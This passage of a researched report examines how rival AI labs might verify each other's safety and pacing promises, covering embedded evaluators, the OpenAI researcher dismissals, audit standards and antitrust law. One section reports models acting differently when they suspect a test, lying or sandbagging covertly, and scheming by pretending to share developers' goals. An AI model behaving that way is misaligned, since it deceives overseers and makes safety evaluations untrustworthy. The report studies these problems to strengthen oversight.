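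Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it wanted approval rights only over reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot was evidently an exception, since METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

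One of the two safeguards against leaks that the parties discussed was to have the lab's employees observe assessors as they worked. An observer might deter an assessor from copying code. But the observer would also hear every question and see who answered, so the employees best placed to reveal a broken promise might say nothing.

The other safeguard would prevent evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Applying this rule only to individuals would have few drawbacks, but applying it to whole organisations would exclude some of the most experienced assessors, such as METR, which has recently worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An organisation that has examined two companies can also recognise when one's monitoring is weaker than the other's. The company with weaker monitoring would benefit from that comparison even if the assessor told it nothing about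 the other's methods.

No safeguard fully separates trade secrets from safety evidence. Another person with knowledge of the labs' past dealings told Reuters that the two can overlap, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, the evidence about what was speeding up Anthropic's research could help the public judge the danger and also help competitors catch up.

### Why OpenAI dismissed three researchers

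In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

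OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in The Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI suspected the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

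The accounts agree that contact with outside safety organisations was at least part of OpenAI's complaint. They differ on whether the researchers broke a rule and whether the complaint was the real reason, and outsiders can't settle the dispute from what either side has published. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with such organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

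Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious, which could greatly reduce the chance of detection. Suppose ten engineers at B know about a skipped test, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The chance that at least one does is 65 percent. If fear halves each engineer's chance of talking, it falls to 40 percent. If the assessor can also speak to only two of the ten, it falls to about 10 percent, less than half of the 22 percent that was enough to deter cheating in the earlier example.

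California's whistleblower protections may not help much here, since it is not clear that they cover an engineer who confides in an assessor.

### Proposed standards

The developers negotiated these terms case by case, but several groups have proposed common standards. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, suggested four assurance levels, ranging from audits of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The 2026 inspections seem much closer to the lowest level than to the highest. METR and Redwood's three weeks at OpenAI gave readers some information about one system in July, but an agreement between A and B would need to hold every month.

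Labeling each evaluation with its level of assurance would also help readers. At present a company can describe both a two-day visit and a four-month study as independent evaluations, and A would have to read the details to tell them apart.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, asks for more specific terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, sets out five:

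1. Evaluators are independent of the companies and keep full editorial control, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can explain their methods and access, speak to the company's board without a filter and publish evidence. Companies may redact only for a limited time and for a few listed reasons, such as security and privacy.
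4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and funding continues in spite of them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, including private conversations with employees.

OpenAI's choice of four organisations with different specialities fits the second condition quite well. The approved staff list and the lack of access to Slack fall short of the fifth condition. On the third condition, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind those conclusions.

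The letter also refers to AEF-1, an earlier standard that the Forum released in December 2025. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. The checklist covers whether staff work for the evaluated company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not job offers or recent employment. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One of METR's evaluators discussed a job with Anthropic during the work there. METR disclosed this, but could still answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment.

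Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 prohibits control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors, though evaluators must disclose any shares a competitor holds in them. This could matter at OpenAI, because Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Goodfire also has ties to OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the offer down.

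A second opinion is worth less if it comes from people with the same funders and colleagues, which weakens the case for relying on several assessors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the first part of Bak-Coleman's critique, describes a small network in which people move between evaluators, AI companies and a few charitable funders. One METR board member, for example, previously advised Transluce. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, which is one of OpenAI's assessors, founded and chairs the Forum, the group that writes the standards for assessors. None of this shows that a conflict of interest changed a finding.

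Apollo Research has published norms that bar anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, rule out work that would misrepresent Apollo's research, and limit sensitive information to as few people as practical. The last norm could reassure a developer that fears leaks. But an assessor that sets its own rules also decides whether it has followed them, so a developer relying on its assessment of another developer would still need someone else to check.

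Apollo Research has separately proposed that outside assessment of whole training runs become standard. Assessors would study partly trained versions of a model, the tasks and rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo thinks testing only the finished model won't be enough to detect scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's goals while pursuing others.

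### What more access would not fix

Even an assessor with an employee's access and unlimited time would have to use the tests that exist. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about behaviour outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Each step from a single model to a complete product to a group of interacting agents adds more sources of variation, and she called the situation "a mess". The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together, so even good tests of one agent at a time might have missed it.

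Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo trained models to avoid covert actions, such as lying or deliberately doing badly in a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the training made these remarks more explicit. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed the remarks and decreased when they added them, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the test.

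More testing would not solve this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of tasks it thinks are real and 0.4 percent of tasks it thinks are tests, and recognises 90 percent of tests. It will misbehave in about 1.4 percent of tests (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 10), roughly a seventh of the rate in real use. Running ten times as many tests would give a more precise estimate of the 1.4 percent, but would not bring it any closer to the real rate.

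Deeper access can help somewhat. Training records may show that a model earned rewards for cheating even if it behaves well in tests, and logs of internal use record what it did when it had less reason to suspect a test. This is a good argument for Apollo's training-run assessments. But a model that expects staff to monitor it may be careful in internal use too.

The developers also still choose their assessors. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that many assessors are small and can come to depend on contracts from a single AI company, and that assessors' staff may own shares in a company they assess or hope to work there later. They compare these conflicts of interest to those of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which earned millions from consulting for Enron and overlooked signs of fraud.

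METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment for its assessments, although its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that companies have given it access and free use of their models. Access may be worth more to such an organisation than a fee. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR has assessed DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download, without their Chinese developers' involvement, but it could not study OpenAI's largest training run that way.

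AI developers could copy two parts of the Gujarat reform, assigning auditors and re-checking their work, without revealing anything more to the public. For example, an outside body could decide which of OpenAI's four assessors examined which question, and ask another of the four to repeat a sample of the work.

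## Legal analysis: what competitors may tell one another

A and B could break antitrust law even if they agreed on an assessor and gave it everything it asked for. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on and, to a lesser extent, what they may tell one another. To check a pacing agreement, A would want to know when B plans to train its next model, how capable it will be and when customers will get it. Companies colluding to overcharge their customers would want much the same information.

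Suppose A earns $100 million a month from its best model and would cut the price by a fifth if it thought B was about to release a better one. Then A learns that B has promised to release nothing new for six months. A keeps its price the same, and over those six months its customers pay $120 million more for the same service than they would have after the cut, although nobody at either company has mentioned prices.

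Verification can also help sustain a cartel. In Green and Porter's model, firms fall into price wars because they cannot observe one another's output, and a reliable auditor would prevent those wars by reporting what each firm produced. The detection threshold works the same way whether companies have promised to test their models or to keep prices high, so a judge might find a well-monitored pacing agreement more worrying than a loosely monitored one.

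### Agreements to limit output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not stop a developer from delaying its own model for as long as it likes, provided the developer decides alone.

Courts condemn some agreements "per se", without weighing their effects. Holland & Knight's examples are price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight think the choice between these two standards would decide a case about pacing. A court might see a promise to slow down together as a bare restriction on output, and a good motive would be unlikely to save it. Joint spending on safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would look very different.

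The most awkward precedent for pacing AI development is a 1978 Supreme Court case about safety. A society of professional engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because it assumed that competition itself was harmful. The argument for pacing rests on a similar claim, that competition makes developers move too fast.

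A and B's original promise, to test each model before staff use it, is easier to defend because it leaves each company free to choose its own training plans, prices and release dates, and customers may value a tested product. Even so, companies can use a shared safety standard to hide an attempt to exclude competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an American safety code.

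If competitors exchange information without agreeing to limit anything, courts normally apply the rule of reason. They ask how many companies are in the market, whether the information concerns the past or the future, and whether it identifies individual companies. Frontier AI has very few companies, so almost any detailed exchange about future plans would be risky. A court could also treat the exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement.

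### What the research law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984 protects genuine joint research. Courts must judge such projects by the rule of reason. If the members notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who later wins damages from them recovers only their actual loss, instead of three times that amount. The Act covers joint testing and the exchange of research information, so A and B could probably use it to develop a shared set of hacking tests.

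The Act gives much less protection to a pacing agreement. With narrow exceptions, it doesn't protect an agreement that restricts its members' other research, and a promise to slow one's own training is that kind of restriction. It protects organisations that write technical standards, but not the competing companies on their committees.

The difference between single and triple damages can be large. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an unlawful slowdown made the service worth 5 percent less for a year. The actual loss would be $120 million, and triple damages $360 million.

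### From vulnerabilities to agreed limits

In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq considers this a useful model for exchanging AI vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. It places discussions of capabilities, release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation closer to the legal line. The same reasoning gives a rough order for the exchanges that A and B might consider:

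| What A and B share | Use for verification | Use for collusion | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Shows which weaknesses to check for | Very little | Low |
| Test methods | Lets both run the same tests | Little, unless the tests shut out smaller companies | Low |
| Test results | Shows what a model can do | Reveals who is ahead | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones |
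| Training schedules | Shows whether B is slowing down | Tells A how long it can wait before improving its product | High |
| Agreed limits | Gives an auditor a rule to check | Ends competition on speed | Highest |

A's question about whether B tested on time falls somewhere in the middle, because the dates of past tests show how fast B has moved but not what it plans to do. A shared limit on perplexity would belong in the bottom row, even if every company published its own figures.

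The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, works mostly at the safer end. In March 2025 it announced that its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and flaws, such as ways of getting around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to break into AI systems or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm

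Information about capabilities carries more legal risk than the other information members share because it could reveal a member's progress on an unreleased model. The agreement helps members defend against shared dangers, but it does little to verify anyone's conduct, since a member that reports nothing may not have looked for problems.

### Does pacing need a waiver?

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between developers "or at least" enabled them. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the government would not have to take part, but it would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Miller (2026), an antitrust lawyer, describes the waiver as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, the riskiest subject in the table.

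OpenAI took a different position. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman as saying that companies don't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work. His head of policy, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and saw no need for a waiver to discuss it.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, distrusted the request for an antitrust exemption because AI companies were also asking for regulation. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that keep smaller ones out, and an exemption would then let the large ones cooperate without that competition. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said (quoted in Mondaq). He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust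 exemptions*. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

Several current and former officials think existing law is enough. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, suggested that it already allows for cooperation on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who held that job under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, and that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products.

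These officials are convincing about vulnerabilities and test methods. But the 2014 statement on cyber threats doesn't cover joint limits on training, so it doesn't address Amodei's request. The main disagreement is over whether each company could slow down by itself. If Kanter is right that it could, a joint limit adds little except the danger of a cartel. If developers are instead in a prisoner's dilemma, like A and B, the payoffs have to change, and regulation or liability for accidents could change them without an agreement between competitors.

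Legal uncertainty may also deter lawful exchanges. Suppose a developer's lawyers see a 5 percent chance that a court would award $360 million over a joint testing project. The expected cost is $18 million before legal fees. The developer might gain only a few million dollars from the project, because most of the benefit of safer AI goes to other people, so it would decline to take part.

One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) accepted that fear of legal risk could discourage useful cooperation but still opposed an exemption. Most of the experts wanted guidance from the agencies instead. Another expert warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber published only a selection of anonymous responses, so its summary is weak evidence of how common each view is among specialists.

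### The guidance that has not arrived

On 17 September Woodward said the government was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover new threats from AI. He offered any frontier developer a meeting, but said none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. They may have done this after Woodward spoke, or approached other offices. In mid-November the Chamber's experts were still recommending guidance.

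A company that can't wait for general guidance could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. A and B could describe exactly which test records they would share, who would see them and how long they would keep them. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. Mondaq notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive, but only Congress can create a new exemption.

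The White House accord doesn't provide an antitrust exemption either, though its signatories may feel safer meeting about standards because the president signed it too. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval gave no immunity to oil companies that had propped up petrol prices.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of AI products filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that subscribers will get less for their money. They are asking for triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

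Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also argue that requesting a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

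The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding among themselves that competition is too dangerous. The engineers defended their agreement with the same argument and lost in 1978. The plaintiffs don't claim the safety fears are fake, and their lead lawyer says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, showing that competitors behaved alike is not enough. Four executives who publicly support slowing down may have made a deal, or they may just hold similar opinions. Lehane's remark shows that three of the companies were talking about safety, but not that they had agreed on a pace. The plaintiffs would also have to show what subscribers lost, which means estimating how good the products would have been without the alleged deal.

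In October, SpaceXAI was trying to separate itself from the case and move its part to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company split off, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). The ruling was procedural and did not address whether the companies had made an unlawful agreement.

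The case may already affect verification. If a request for a waiver can become evidence of guilt, companies have a reason not to take up Woodward's offer of a meeting. They also face opposing pressure from nonprofits, which sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a California state court on 12 November to freeze the development of advanced AI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

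### A neutral collector of data

A and B could reduce the risk by not exchanging data directly. Each would sign its own contract with a neutral collector and give the collector its training schedules, test records and access logs. The collector would compare these with a fixed rule and report only "complied", "did not comply" or "could not tell". A's managers would never see B's schedule, so they could not use it to set prices.

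Averages would protect the companies less well. If training runs at A and B averaged 100 days and A's lasted 120, A would know that B's lasted 80. For years the antitrust agencies said they would normally not challenge certain surveys of health-care providers if an outside party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five providers, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew this assurance in 2023. An AI survey would have had difficulty meeting those conditions anyway, because there are only four or five frontier developers.

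A lawyer would probably prefer reports based on old data, but slow detection weakens deterrence, as it did in the repeated game.

The limit itself is the bigger problem. If A and B have agreed not to train any model above a certain size before June, A already knows the most useful thing about B's plans, and when the collector reports that B has complied, A can rely on that knowledge. Cartels have used similar services. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for makers of plastic additives, collected and supplied their sales data, and offered to mediate their disputes. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines against it, although it sold no additives itself. So although a neutral collector makes exchanging information safer, using one doesn't make an unlawful limit lawful.

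The collector would have far fewer legal problems if a government set the limit, because each company would be obeying the law and the collector would be checking on behalf of the state. Competitors are generally allowed to lobby together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition. Ferguson, however, suspects that the regulations themselves would protect large companies. Holland & Knight point out that each company can also invite embedded evaluators on its own, without an agreement between rivals. Either way, the collector would still have to find out whether B had left a sixth model out of its records.

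### How Europe differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A pacing agreement closely fits that description because it would limit technical development. Competitors can break the law by revealing their plans at even a single meeting, and authorities may presume that the companies used what they heard.

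But the treaty contains a written exception, which US law lacks. An agreement can be lawful if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and prove it if anyone challenges them. A and B could argue that joint testing makes their models safer for customers. They would find it harder to show that a general slowdown was necessary, or that its benefits reached the customers who had to wait for better models.

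The closest European precedent comes from the car industry. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their technical cooperation raised no concern, including joint work on software that controls the cleaning fluid. AI developers could ask the Commission for similar guidance before they start cooperating. They would need to satisfy it even if the US government granted Amodei's waiver, because an American waiver has no force in the EU.
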